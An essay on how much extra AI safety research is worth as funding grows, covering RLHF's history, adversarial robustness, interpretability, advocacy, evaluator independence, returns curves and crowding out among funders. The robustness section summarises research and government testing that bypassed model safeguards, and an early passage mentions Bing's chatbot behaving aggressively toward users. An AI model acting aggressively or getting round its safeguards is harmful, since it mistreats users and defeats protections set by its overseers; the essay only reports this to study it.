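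His critics thought that RLHF had done real harm by making AI more profitable. One estimated that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed most of it to RLHF. This critic doubted that others would have developed RLHF at the same time anyway. Apart from Anthropic, whose staff largely came from OpenAI, no other company focused on making AI more capable had set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT's release.

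Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because its chat interface was free and convenient, and that training on well-written sample dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He believed John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, and thought Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good without the earlier work. The critic was unconvinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the project if someone had argued forcefully against it. Teams with no connection to the original researchers would have been better evidence.

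Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023. The critic relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the alternatives to RLHF weren't good enough for a commercial product. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since older models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as much as Bing did. None of them knew how Microsoft had trained it, so the episode is weak evidence for either side.

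The two sides differed less once they gave numbers. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano guessed that his own work between 2017 and 2020 had brought it forward by a few days.

Another reader argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the early work must have been neutral. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot, and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. He is right, but harms that come sooner matter too. If early work brought RLHF forward by two years, its benefits include up to two years of earlier follow-up research, and its harms include up to two years of earlier products. Defenders of the work are therefore inconsistent if they call the products inevitable but credit the work with all the research that followed.

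RLHF made products better, so the case that it would have arrived eventually seems strong to me, but the case that it would have arrived as early as it did seems much weaker.

 

Companies have less reason to fund work on some of the problems Christiano wanted researchers to take up next, because a fault that customers never see costs a company little until it causes an accident. These problems include failures too rare to show up in training, and models that appear to have information they don't include in their answers to users.

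### Adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. In the classic attack, someone alters a photograph of a cat too slightly for people to notice, but an image classifier mistakes the cat for something else. Few topics in AI safety have attracted so many papers. Security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a list of them that had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. At an assumed $50,000 a paper, the list represents about $685 million of research.

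Progress has been modest even on simplified versions of the problem. One standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and limits how much the attacker may change each picture. The best model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) classified 73.71% of the pictures correctly under attack, a 3% improvement on the previous record. People also failed to recognise many of the altered pictures that the model got wrong, so some of its errors were due to flaws in the test.

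Many apparent advances didn't last. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) recounts how researchers used tailored attacks to get past more than 50 defences published at leading conferences.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, warned that another decade of work might produce no meaningful progress either. They think that language models have made the problem harder in three ways:

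- "Harmful" text has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and that model can be wrong or open to attack itself.
- An attacker can type anything at all, and skilled people still find better attacks than automated searches do.
- Companies change their models without notice, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat a test.

Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, so companies do sometimes pay for research that casts doubt on their own defences.

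Government testers have seen more improvement. For certain kinds of malicious request, they needed 40 times as much expert effort to bypass one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier (UK AI Security Institute, *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). The time they needed to find a general method of bypassing the safeguards rose from minutes to several hours (UK government, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). But they found weaknesses in every system they tested.

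These findings are compatible. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack in the average case, but deny that there has been much progress against the worst case. A safeguard that takes an expert several hours to break will stop most casual misuse, which is the kind most likely to embarrass a company, but not a well-funded attacker who needs to succeed only once.

The 13,697 papers are poor evidence that the problem is close to solved, but the fact that it is unsolved doesn't mean one more paper would help. Someone choosing a project may find better opportunities in checking other people's defences. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* predicts that many academics will lack the money or the incentive to test defences they didn't invent, because attacks on language models take so much computing power. Government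 institutes test some of the defences in the leading companies' products, but they have little reason to test every defence that academics publish.

### Interpretability

Interpretability research started with a few researchers in the late 2010s, who tried to work out what individual parts of image-recognition systems did. Chris Olah, the best known of them, worked on this at Google and then at OpenAI. In 2021 he helped to found Anthropic, where interpretability became one of the main research programmes. Google DeepMind also built an interpretability team. In July 2025 the White House's AI plan recommended a public interpretability programme under DARPA, the American military's research agency.

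Some of this later investment may not have come without the early work. One of the first researchers co-founded the company that became a main funder, so the early work and the later spending had partly the same cause. Developers also have a commercial motive to invest, since understanding why a model misbehaves helps them fix it sooner.

That motive is strongest for tools that help engineers find ordinary faults. It is weaker for methods that would let outsiders check a company's claims about its model, or that would still work on a model trained in ways that conceal its reasoning. A newcomer should therefore look at what the company teams publish before deciding that a topic is crowded.

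Some funders avoid interpretability for a different reason. The grantmaker who favours theoretical work expects interpretability to help developers make models more capable before it helps anyone make them safe, and so considers most of it harmful to fund. If that is right, the growth in company funding should worry funders rather than reassure them. This is a minority view, and it depends on a guess about which discoveries will come first.

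### Whether Anthropic's donors will pay for the same work

Pledges from Anthropic's founders and staff could change what gets funded or add to what companies already do. One critic expects the vast majority of the money to go to inoffensive safety research of the kind AI companies were already doing, and thinks such research is unlikely to prevent human extinction. Another fears the money will draw people from political campaigning into technical jobs. Transformer called it reasonable to suspect that little would reach groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI.

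Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, has argued for helping companies take more risk-reducing measures that don't slow them down. Companies are more likely to adopt safeguards that take little money or time, so work on these can reduce risk even if it resembles what companies already do. Critics regard this argument as motivated reasoning by people whose wealth depends on the industry.

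Karnofsky's position gives him an incentive to believe the argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. The main disagreement is about how hard the problem is. If methods that fit into normal product development can make advanced AI safe, more money for those methods lowers the risk, though each extra dollar does less as the total grows. If only halting AI development would be enough, the same money does very little to lower the risk, even if the research goes well.

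Even on topics that companies research, donors can also pay for work that companies don't supply, such as open publication and tests of rival companies' models. The forecaster behind the $1.6 billion estimate would spend most of the money on computing power, so that AI systems could do safety research during a period of very rapid progress. Few people have worked out how to do that well.

### Policy advocacy

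Policy advocacy has fewer natural funders than technical research. Quick estimates in Dickens's review for Rethink Priorities suggest that work on getting safety measures adopted, such as drafting laws and briefing politicians, receives less than 10% as much funding as research. Dickens also cites a count from LinkedIn data that found three times as many governance researchers as governance advocates. The review covers 77 organisations, but it is his own assessment rather than a survey of the field, and it does not represent Rethink Priorities' views. He spent three months on it, has no background in policy, and did not seriously try to measure how much money goes to each kind of work.

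Still, funders also have reasons to underfund advocacy. Advocates often want laws that would cost AI companies money, and Dickens thinks the companies' political spending mostly works against safety regulation. The largest private foundation in the field faces legal limits on lobbying. Growth in total spending doesn't remove either obstacle, so advocacy may well remain short of money even though the field as a whole is well funded.

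Anthropic and its employees do fund some advocacy on AI policy. The company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, public education about AI and American leadership in the technology. By March 2026 Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, several of them known for supporting AI safety laws. An advocate whose aims match Anthropic's may therefore raise money more easily than one who wants to stop the company from building its next model.

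Some funders may also avoid advocacy because they think it does harm. Dickens says that people he respects believe it backfires by default, although he doesn't understand why. He concluded from research on protests that peaceful ones raise public support, and he infers, without direct evidence, that milder forms of advocacy are unlikely to backfire. He agrees that some past advocacy backfired, because telling people how important AI would become encouraged them to build it.

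### Evaluators who can't take the money

AI companies may be willing to pay independent evaluators, but the payment would give people less reason to trust the results. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk-management decisions. In practice it has generally been stricter than this, and it has declined donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, does accept money from large AI companies. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees.

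If rules like METR's exclude both Anthropic's own fund and its founders, an evaluator that follows them could seek funding from only about $66 billion of the $248 billion promised, and perhaps less.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy recommends that large AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it bars anyone with a financial interest in Anthropic from reviewing Anthropic's. Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, has pointed out that the company's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A nonprofit that accepts their donations may have a larger budget but no longer be able to claim that it is independent.

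Public funding avoids this particular conflict. The UK's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems, but one institute can't do all the checks that a growing industry needs. The grantmaker who avoids interpretability also avoids evaluation, arguing that funders have put far too much into evaluation and that finding out a system is dangerous doesn't make it safe. Even if there is too much testing overall, there could still be too little by people the companies don't pay.

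### Questions to ask about a particular project

A researcher or donor can use these questions to judge whether others would do a project anyway:

1. Would customers notice if no one did it? If they would, companies will probably do it eventually, and the main uncertainty is when.
2. Who would lose money if it succeeded? A result that could delay a product or support a strict law has fewer possible funders than its general topic suggests.
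3. Have people with no connection to the first researchers started similar work? Independent starts are better evidence than a large team whose members all learned the idea from one another.
4. Do recent grants cover this exact question, or only the broad subject? It takes an afternoon to read the project descriptions, and a heading such as "alignment" can hide almost any gap.
5. Why have funders passed it over? A legal restriction or a shortage of staff leaves the project's value intact, whereas a fear that it would do harm may not. Grantmakers who have turned down similar proposals can often say which it was.
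6. Could the people who need the result use it if a company produced it? A company may keep the work private, and regulators may not trust a test that the company designed for itself.
7. When would someone else finish it? Even a rough range of dates is useful, because the researcher can compare it with the possible deadlines.

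## Calculating the value of extra research from the total expected

Calculating how much good one more unit of research would do requires the slope of the returns curve at *r* as well as the relevance-weighted total, because the marginal value is *I* × *p*′(*r*). Nobody can measure that curve for a problem that is still unsolved, but our uncertainty about how hard the problem is implies a rough shape for it.

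### Why returns are roughly logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt begins with a simplified problem that is completely solved once people have spent a fixed amount of resources, *D*, on it. Spending less than *D* achieves nothing. We can estimate *D* fairly well for giving every child a laptop, but for building an economical fusion reactor or writing down human values precisely, we may not know it even to within a factor of ten. His rough test for this kind of ignorance is that no tenfold range, such as $1 billion to $10 billion, has more than a 30% chance of containing *D*.

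Someone this ignorant has little reason to think that *D* lies between $1 billion and $2 billion rather than between $2 billion and $4 billion. Cotton-Barratt therefore gives every doubling the same probability, from the lowest plausible difficulty, *x*, to the highest, *y*. The chance that a total of *r* is enough is then:

*p*(*r*) = ln(*r*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of this curve is the extra chance of success from one more unit:

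*p*′(*r*) = 1 ÷ (*r* × ln(*y*/*x*))

Since ln(*y*/*x*) doesn't depend on *r*, an extra unit is worth a constant divided by *r*, so a tenfold rise in *r* cuts the marginal value to a tenth. The table assumes, for illustration, that the difficulty could be anywhere from $10 million to $1 trillion.

| Total spent by the deadline | Chance of a solution | Extra chance from another $10 million |
|---|---|---|
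| $1 billion | 40% | 0.087 percentage points |
| $10 billion | 60% | 0.0087 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 80% | 0.00087 percentage points |

Extra research can be worth more than it costs even when other people's investment has greatly reduced its marginal value. If failure would cost the world $10 trillion, another $10 million of research is worth about $8.7 billion on average in the top row and $87 million in the bottom one. The bottom figure is a hundred times lower because of other people's investment, but it is still almost nine times the cost of the research. Whether someone should fund the research depends on what else they could do with the money.

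Past failure changes the calculation a little. If researchers have already spent $5 billion and would have recognised a solution, the problem must take more than that to solve. The range of possible difficulties now starts at $5 billion instead of $10 million, which lowers the divisor ln(*y*/*x*) from 11.5 to 5.3. At a total of $10 billion, another $10 million adds 0.019 percentage points rather than 0.0087. This assumes that the problem has a solution. Someone who thinks there is only a 50% chance of this should halve the answer, and should lower that probability as failures accumulate.

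The even spread is an approximation. Cotton-Barratt expects real beliefs to follow a smooth curve, with middling difficulties more likely than extreme ones. In his example, the even spread is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range, which is a small error compared with the uncertainty about *r*.

### Evidence from whole research fields

The argument so far concerns the expected benefit of work on one unsolved problem. Cotton-Barratt argues that the actual output of a field with many problems should follow a similar curve. Suppose a field has about as many problems that take 10 to 100 units of work as problems that take 100 to 1,000, and that the harder ones are no more valuable on average. If people solve the easiest problems first, the second group yields no more benefit than the first but takes about ten times as much work.

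Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field that divides its effort equally among all the unsolved ones. It had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. When total work rose from 200 to 1,000 units, the marginal value fell to about a quarter, whereas it would have fallen to a fifth under logarithmic returns. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units it fell by a factor of only 1.4, instead of 2, because few problems were left and each got more attention. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9 over the same range. He suspects that this slower decline is mostly an artefact of the model, since real fields tend to find more questions as they grow.

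If a field's resources grow exponentially and its returns are logarithmic, it should produce results at a steady rate. Cotton-Barratt found several cases that fit this pattern. Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries come at a constant rate while the resources for science grow exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has stayed roughly level despite exponential growth in spending. In manufacturing, each doubling of production tends to cut the cost of a product by a fixed percentage, which logarithmic returns to learning would explain.

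This evidence supports diminishing returns better than it supports any exact curve. Other factors may have affected drug approvals, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges, and counts of first-rate discoveries depend on what the counter considers first-rate. The trend also depends on the unit of output. By one estimate, doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But because chips now have many more transistors, each researcher adds about 58,000 times as many a year. Returns have therefore fallen if measured in doublings but risen if measured in transistors. For AI safety, the relevant unit is the reduction in the chance of harm, and nobody has historical data on that.

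Returns may also diminish more slowly in new fields. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones. If output grows with the square root of resources, a tenfold rise in *r* cuts the marginal value by a factor of only 3.2. The number of first-rate contributors is an uncertain proxy for progress, but AI safety is a young field, so the tenfold cut in marginal value implied by a logarithmic pattern may be too large.

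### Averaging over uncertain totals

Assessors often average the possible totals and put the average into the formula. If returns are logarithmic, this can greatly understate the value of extra research.

Suppose the total, *r*, has an equal chance of being $1 billion or $100 billion. The value of an extra unit depends on 1/*r*, which is 1 per billion if the total is $1 billion and 0.01 if it is $100 billion. These average to 0.505 per billion. Dividing 1 by the average total of $50.5 billion instead gives 0.020 per billion, which is about 25 times too low.

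The error is larger when the possible totals are further apart. If a forecaster is 90% confident that the total will be between $1 billion and $100 billion, with a bell curve over the logarithm of spending, the value of extra research is about 7 times what the average total implies. Uncertainty about the pledge by Anthropic's founders causes little error for a 2035 deadline. In the no-growth case from the earlier forecast, the total is $34 billion if Anthropic's shares keep their value and $20.5 billion if they lose three quarters of it. If these are equally likely and nothing else changes, using the average total gives an answer about 6% too low.

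Averaging 1/*r* can also mislead, because 1/*r* becomes very large as *r* approaches zero. If the forecaster in the first example added a 1% chance that the total would be only $10 million, her estimate would almost triple. To prevent this, she should rule out any total below the relevance-weighted amount that people have already spent, since *r* includes past work.

In the first example, 99% of the expected value comes from the case in which others spend only $1 billion, so the researcher should ask whether her project would still work in that case. A finished safeguard that a small team can install doesn't depend on a large future workforce. A plan to write standards for such a workforce may be nearly worthless if the workforce never appears, and multiplying the plan's full benefit by the average of 1/*r* would then greatly overestimate its value.

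### When risk and investment are correlated

The calculation above assumes the danger is the same however much others spend. The two may be related, because people tend to spend more on dangers that have become obvious. For example, a series of serious AI accidents could both raise the estimated risk and persuade governments to pay for research.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe without a solution is 1% if others spend $1 billion and 20% if they spend $100 billion. The value of an extra unit of research is proportional to the risk divided by total spending, so the average across the two cases is (1% × 1 + 20% × 0.01) ÷ 2, or 0.006. An assessor who ignored the correlation between risk and spending, and used the average risk of 10.5% in both cases, would get 0.053, about nine times too much.

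If the risks are reversed, at 20% with low spending and 1% with high spending, the answer is 0.10, nearly double the estimate that ignores the correlation. This could happen if dangerous systems arrived before most of the money did, or if the same carelessness led people both to build risky systems and to neglect research.

The correct procedure is to calculate the value in each case and then average the results. The risk used in each case should be the risk *before* counting what others' research achieves. An assessor who lowers the risk because heavy spending will probably solve the problem, and then also divides by a large *r*, counts the same research against the project twice.

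### When others will solve the problem in time

If others are certain to find a solution before the deadline, extra research can only bring it forward. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt calculates that an extra dollar of research brings the solution forward by 1/*R* years, where *R* is the field's annual spending when it succeeds.

Suppose someone adds $10 million to a field that will be spending $10 billion a year when it succeeds. Everyone else then has to spend $10 million less to reach the solution. They would spend that amount in a thousandth of a year, so the solution arrives about nine hours earlier.

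The relevant *R* is annual spending in the year of success. At the current rate of perhaps $2 billion a year for all AI safety work, $10 million would gain about 44 hours. If spending grew 1.6-fold a year and success came in 2033, the field would be spending about $54 billion a year by then, and $10 million would gain less than two hours.

Getting the solution nine hours earlier may still be worthwhile. If the solution would prevent $50 billion of harm every year, having it nine hours earlier would prevent about $50 million of harm, five times what the extra work cost. But if the only harm is a catastrophe several years after the solution arrives, getting it earlier is worth almost nothing. Cotton-Barratt also counts the money that others no longer need to spend, after discounting it for the delay and for how well they will use it. He thinks this rarely changes the answer by more than a factor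 of two.

When the deadline is uncertain, the nine hours matter because the catastrophe might happen during them. At a steady 2% chance a year, the probability of that is about 1 in 50,000. This is the same benefit that the logarithmic formula counts as a higher chance of success by the deadline, so an assessor should use one method or the other rather than add the results.

The gain is much larger in areas where few others work. If everyone else spends a total of $5 million a year on a method, another $10 million could finish it up to two years sooner. The earlier example of a researcher who beats a company by three years is such a case. However, finishing one method early speeds up the whole solution only if other people are waiting for it.

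For problems without a deadline, Cotton-Barratt suggests a quick estimate of the value of an extra dollar:

(*B* ÷ *R*) × *P* ÷ ln(*y*/*z*)

*B* is the yearly benefit of a solution, *R* is present yearly spending, and *z* is the total spent so far. *P* is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches *y*. An example for nuclear fusion assumes a benefit of $1 trillion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. On these assumptions, each extra dollar produces $22 of benefit.

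He can use present spending and ignore future growth because faster growth has two effects that cancel under his assumptions, which are that growth is steady and that the discounted value of a year with the solution stays constant. Faster growth makes the field more likely to succeed soon, but it also means that an extra dollar brings success forward by less. These effects don't cancel for a problem with a deadline, since success after the deadline has no value. An assessor who applies the fusion formula to such a problem makes the mistake of using this year's spending.

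All these calculations assume that others' spending stays the same whatever the researcher does. Cotton-Barratt uses this assumption only as a starting point, because it leaves out crowding in and crowding out.

### Problems that don't follow the curve

The case for logarithmic returns depends on not knowing how difficult a problem is, so they are a poor guide when people know roughly what a job will take. Hauling away a pile of rubbish, for example, costs about the same per tonne from the first load to the last, so other people's money doesn't reduce the value of an extra dollar until it covers the whole job. After that, an extra dollar is worth nothing. Running an established safety test on a fixed list of AI models is similar.

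In early 2020, it was obvious that increasing total spending on a COVID-19 vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would achieve almost nothing, because the money had to pay for supplying billions of people. Yet the curve would have made the first few million dollars look extremely valuable, because nobody had spent anything yet. Cotton-Barratt describes the general case, in which a problem has one part of unknown difficulty and a predictable part that takes, say, 1,000 units, so no total below 1,000 can succeed. A reliable but slow method can also limit the difficulty. If that method takes 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps when the total reaches that amount, and an extra unit spent just short of it is worth far more than the curve implies.

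Political campaigns have thresholds too. A bill that needs 51 votes fails with 50. A campaigner who knew exactly how many votes her side had could work out whether her money would matter. In practice she doesn't know, so her estimate of the bill's chance of passing rises gradually with total spending instead of jumping at one point. It rises fastest where a close vote is likely, which may be well after others have started spending.

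Returns can also rise at first. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld, quoted in a comment on *A cause can be too neglected*, attributes this to learning, economies of scale and specialisation. A lone researcher may spend months building tools that a field of fifty would share. While returns are rising, others' investment makes extra work *more* valuable, so neglect may make a problem a worse choice. Businesses tend to grow out of this stage, since a firm whose costs fall as it expands can undercut its rivals. Charities do so less reliably, because donors may not notice that a larger organisation would do more per dollar.

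For problems with diminishing returns, economists often use a more general curve, on which marginal value is proportional to *r*^(−*η*). Marginal value falls faster when *η* (eta) is higher, and *η* = 1 gives logarithmic returns. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* derives this curve from the supply of things to fund. If a funder takes the best opportunities first, and halving the minimum cost-effectiveness it accepts always doubles the total amount it can spend, returns are logarithmic. If halving that minimum always multiplies the total by a little more than six, *η* is about 0.375. Open Philanthropy used that figure in 2021 for the funding opportunities of GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective charities, but it has treated returns to its own grantmaking as logarithmic by default.

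In the discussion of that essay, Cotton-Barratt was still drawn to the logarithmic curve for the difficulty of making important breakthroughs. He thought a slower decline in returns might suit a funder of research, who can always find plenty of mediocre projects to pay for. Both views can be right, because more money may keep producing competent papers long after it has stopped producing many breakthroughs.

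Marginal value can also fall faster than 1/*r*. Some people who know nothing about a problem's difficulty prefer a Pareto distribution, which sets no upper limit on difficulty and in which the chance that the problem needs more than *r* falls as a power of *r*. Under this distribution, after *z* units of failed work, the next unit has an *α*/*z* chance of succeeding, where *α* measures how quickly very high difficulties become unlikely. But someone adding to a future total of *r* must also allow for the chance that others will have succeeded before then, which increases *η* to 1 + *α*.

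The last column of the next table repeats the comparison of a $1 billion total with a $100 billion one, at equal odds.

| Returns curve | *η* | A tenfold rise in *r* divides marginal value by | Putting in the average total makes the answer too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant returns | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Philanthropy's curve for GiveWell | 0.375 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Square-root returns | 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
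| Logarithmic returns | 1 | 10 | 25 |
| Pareto difficulty with *α* = 0.5 | 1.5 | 32 | 180 |

The choice of curve therefore matters most when the forecast total is very large or very uncertain. An assessor who can't choose should calculate the value with both square-root and logarithmic returns. If the project looks worthwhile with only one of them, the case for it depends on which curve is correct, and nobody knows that.

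Work on some problems produces no benefit until every part is complete. A critic of 80,000 Hours' framework gives the examples of eliminating an infectious disease and programming a friendly AI, if any small error would make the AI dangerous. He argues that diminishing returns are then largely irrelevant, because someone has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, and every hour contributes equally to the result. This is right if the total work needed is fixed and others will fall short without help. But if others will do enough anyway, each extra hour still only brings completion forward.

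Work on a neglected part of AI safety can become more valuable when others work on the remaining parts. Suppose safety requires three independent parts, each with a 50% chance of being ready in time. Raising the chance for one part by 1 percentage point raises the chance of having all three by 0.25 points (1% × 50% × 50%). If heavy investment raised the chance for each of the other two parts to 90%, the same work would add 0.81 points. A forecast of billions for AI safety may therefore be a reason to work on a part that this money won't fund.

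### Whether neglectedness is a good guide to marginal value

If the returns curve can take so many forms, a low level of spending is less informative about the value of extra research than it looks. In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Oesterheld (2017) accepts that the three factors multiply to give expected value under certain idealised definitions, but doubts that people typically use those definitions. Oesterheld argues that the amount others spend matters only as a proxy for what an extra dollar would do. It is hard to infer the effect of an extra dollar from total spending because returns curves differ in scale as well as shape.

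Large problems can absorb a lot of money before the value of additional funding falls much. Suppose marginal value is proportional to 1/(*s* + *r*), where *r* is the total expected investment and *s* is roughly the amount a problem can absorb before the best opportunities run out. If *s* is $100 million, a rise in *r* from $1 billion to $10 billion cuts the marginal value about ninefold. If *s* is $10 billion, the same rise cuts it by less than half. A budget that would saturate a narrow technical question may therefore be small for AI safety as a whole.

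This version also fixes a problem raised by the critic of 80,000 Hours, that the framework breaks down when nobody has worked on a problem because any effort is then an infinite percentage increase. With *s* in the formula, the first dollar has a finite value. He is also right that the percentages cancel, so that only the good done per extra dollar matters, but this is less damaging. The separate factors are there to help people make the estimate, and they do harm only when someone treats one of them as a reason in its own right. He has often heard people do this by dismissing climate change with little more than the remark that it isn't neglected.

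He also thinks differences between people matter more than differences in crowding. A few people doing unusual things solve a disproportionate share of problems, so someone with rare talents for a crowded field might do more good there than in an empty one. 80,000 Hours already has a separate factor for personal fit, which can make as much as a hundredfold difference. If fit varies that much, a researcher shouldn't change fields over a twofold difference in *r*.

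Another critic disputes the link between neglectedness and marginal value even where returns diminish. If all other donors shared your values, were well informed, and gave each dollar where it did the most good, they would shift money between problems until the last dollar did equal good everywhere they gave. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, a problem ten times as important as another would end up with ten times as much money, and an extra dollar would be worth the same on both. Problems with no money would be the worst choices, since donors would have left them out for good reason.

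Real donors are not that wise or that altruistic. The critic of 80,000 Hours found that only 4 of the 76 British animal charities on a list he went through seemed to focus on factory farming, which he thought most effective altruists would consider the most important current problem in the area. But the argument still has some force if donors know anything that the assessor doesn't, because heavy investment is then evidence that a problem is more important or more tractable than she thought. So if she forecasts that others will spend $50 billion, she should raise her estimate of *I* somewhat, as well as divide by a larger *r*.

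Low spending is weaker evidence against working on a problem when others have less reason than the assessor to care about the people who would benefit. The reason for neglect also affects the forecast of *r*. One essay expects neglect caused by poor reasoning to be less stable than neglect caused by a lack of empathy, because people have their own incentives to correct mistakes about dangers to themselves. It gives climate change and AI as examples of threats that gained resources as they became more obvious. On this view, an assessor should expect *r* to grow faster for research on AI accidents that could hurt voters and customers than for research on the welfare of farmed animals.

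### How much tractability can vary

After estimating importance and total investment, an assessor still has to consider tractability. A defender of the framework argues that one problem is rarely thousands of times more tractable than another. Suppose that doubling the total investment typically has a 10% chance of solving a problem. A problem can't be much more than ten times as tractable as that, because a single doubling would then solve it. A problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for a 10% chance. Most problems that people seriously consider aren't that hard, so their tractability usually falls within a hundredfold range.

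Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar conclusion from the formula. In his model, tractability is *P* ÷ ln(*y*/*z*), where *P* is the probability of success by the time total resources reach *y*, and *z* is the resources spent so far. If two problems have the same *P*, but *y* is ten times *z* for one and a million times *z* for the other, their tractability differs only by a factor of six, because the logarithm of a million is six times the logarithm of ten.

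A reader of the first version objected that this argument partly assumes its conclusion, because it relies on logarithmic returns to keep tractability within bounds. It also leaves out problems that may be impossible or that nobody knows how to begin solving. Physicists don't work on teleportation, and a thousandfold increase in funding would probably not change that. Some proposals for controlling superintelligent systems may be in the same position, in which case low spending on them is not a reason to fund them.

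Where researchers do have a plausible plan, the argument shows how much evidence a claim about tractability needs. Someone might say that others will spend a thousand times as much on problem A as on problem B, but that A is still the better choice because it is a thousand times more tractable. She is almost certainly wrong about the difference in tractability. She could defend A more easily by showing that it is far more important, or that most of the spending won't go to the part she wants to work on.

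## Allowing for how other funders and researchers respond

The calculations so far hold other people's spending fixed. Suppose instead that a donor gives $1 million to a laboratory that studies deception by AI models, and a larger funder then cuts its own grant to the laboratory by $750,000. The laboratory is only $250,000 better off. But the larger funder still has its $750,000, and if it spends the money on something just as useful, the gift does as much good as the donor hoped, though most of that good happens outside the laboratory.

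Let *k* be the change in others' spending on the problem for each extra dollar, so that *k* is negative for crowding out and positive for crowding in. Let *m* be the marginal value of a dollar spent on the problem, and *v* the value of a dollar in the other use that the funders' money goes to or comes from. The value of the extra dollar is then:

(1 + *k*) × *m* − *k* × *v*

The table sets *m* at 1.

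| Others' response | *k* | Other use just as good (*v* = 1) | Half as good (*v* = 0.5) | Worthless (*v* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full crowding out | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Three quarters crowded out | −0.75 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| No response | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 cents crowded in | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

If other funders would spend the money they save on something just as good, crowding them out does not reduce the overall value. An assessor who is worried about crowding out therefore needs to find out what they would do with that money.

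### The public-goods model

Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it. Research that prevents a catastrophe is a public good, so each funder is tempted to let others pay for it.

Suppose a foundation and an heiress have $90 million each. Each wants to maximise total spending on safety research multiplied by the money they keep for other causes, so each does best by giving until the two amounts are equal. If the heiress gives nothing, the foundation gives $45 million. If she gives $30 million, the foundation also gives $30 million, so total spending is $60 million and the foundation has $60 million left. Each extra dollar from one donor reduces the other's gift by 50 cents, and they settle at $30 million each. Both would be better off if each gave $45 million, but each would then prefer to give less.

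If an outside donor now adds $9 million, the foundation and the heiress each give $3 million less. The total rises by only $3 million, to $63 million, so crowding out offsets two thirds of the new gift. With nine such funders instead of two, the total would rise by a tenth of the gift.

Crowding out is complete if the new money comes from the same two funders. Suppose the government taxes each of them $4.5 million and spends the $9 million on safety research. Each funder then gives $4.5 million less, so total funding stays at $60 million.

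That result holds only if the funders still give something after the tax. If the government took $40 million from each, they could cut their gifts only to zero, and the total would rise to $80 million. *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) points out that the theory also assumes that donors see the government's dollars as perfect substitutes for their own and know about the grants when they decide what to give. The theory leaves out any change in charities' fundraising efforts.

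Real donors rarely fit this description. Many enjoy giving for its own sake, which economists call a warm glow, and another person's gift doesn't provide that. Safety funders may also disagree about which research is useful, and then they won't treat one another's grants as substitutes. Both factors make crowding out partial, but we need evidence to estimate how large it is.

### Evidence from charities, medicine and defence

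Andreoni and Payne used the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002 to test whether private donations fell when a charity received a government grant. Most of the charities provided social services such as housing and food aid. Simply comparing grants with donations would be misleading, because an event such as a hurricane can increase both. They therefore used only the variation in grants that they could predict from the seniority of each state's members of Congress, which affects federal spending in the state but presumably not its residents' generosity.

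The simple comparison had suggested no crowding out. After the correction, each $1,000 in grants reduced donations by $757. Nearly all of this fall happened because the charities spent $141 less on fundraising, which brought in about $5.60 per dollar spent. Donors barely reacted directly to the grants. Including the fundraising money it saved, a charity was about $385 better off for each $1,000 in grants.

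The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about $180 to $1,340, and the estimate rises above $1,200 if the sample includes environmental charities. The seniority of politicians is also a rather weak predictor of grants.

The mechanism probably applies to AI safety nonprofits, whose directors may also prefer research to fundraising. But the study measured donations to each charity, not to a whole cause. A donor whom one safety group stops asking may give to another, so crowding out across the field could be much smaller than 76%. A large funder can also limit crowding out by requiring grantees to keep raising money elsewhere. This would help little if donors were giving less in response to the grant itself.

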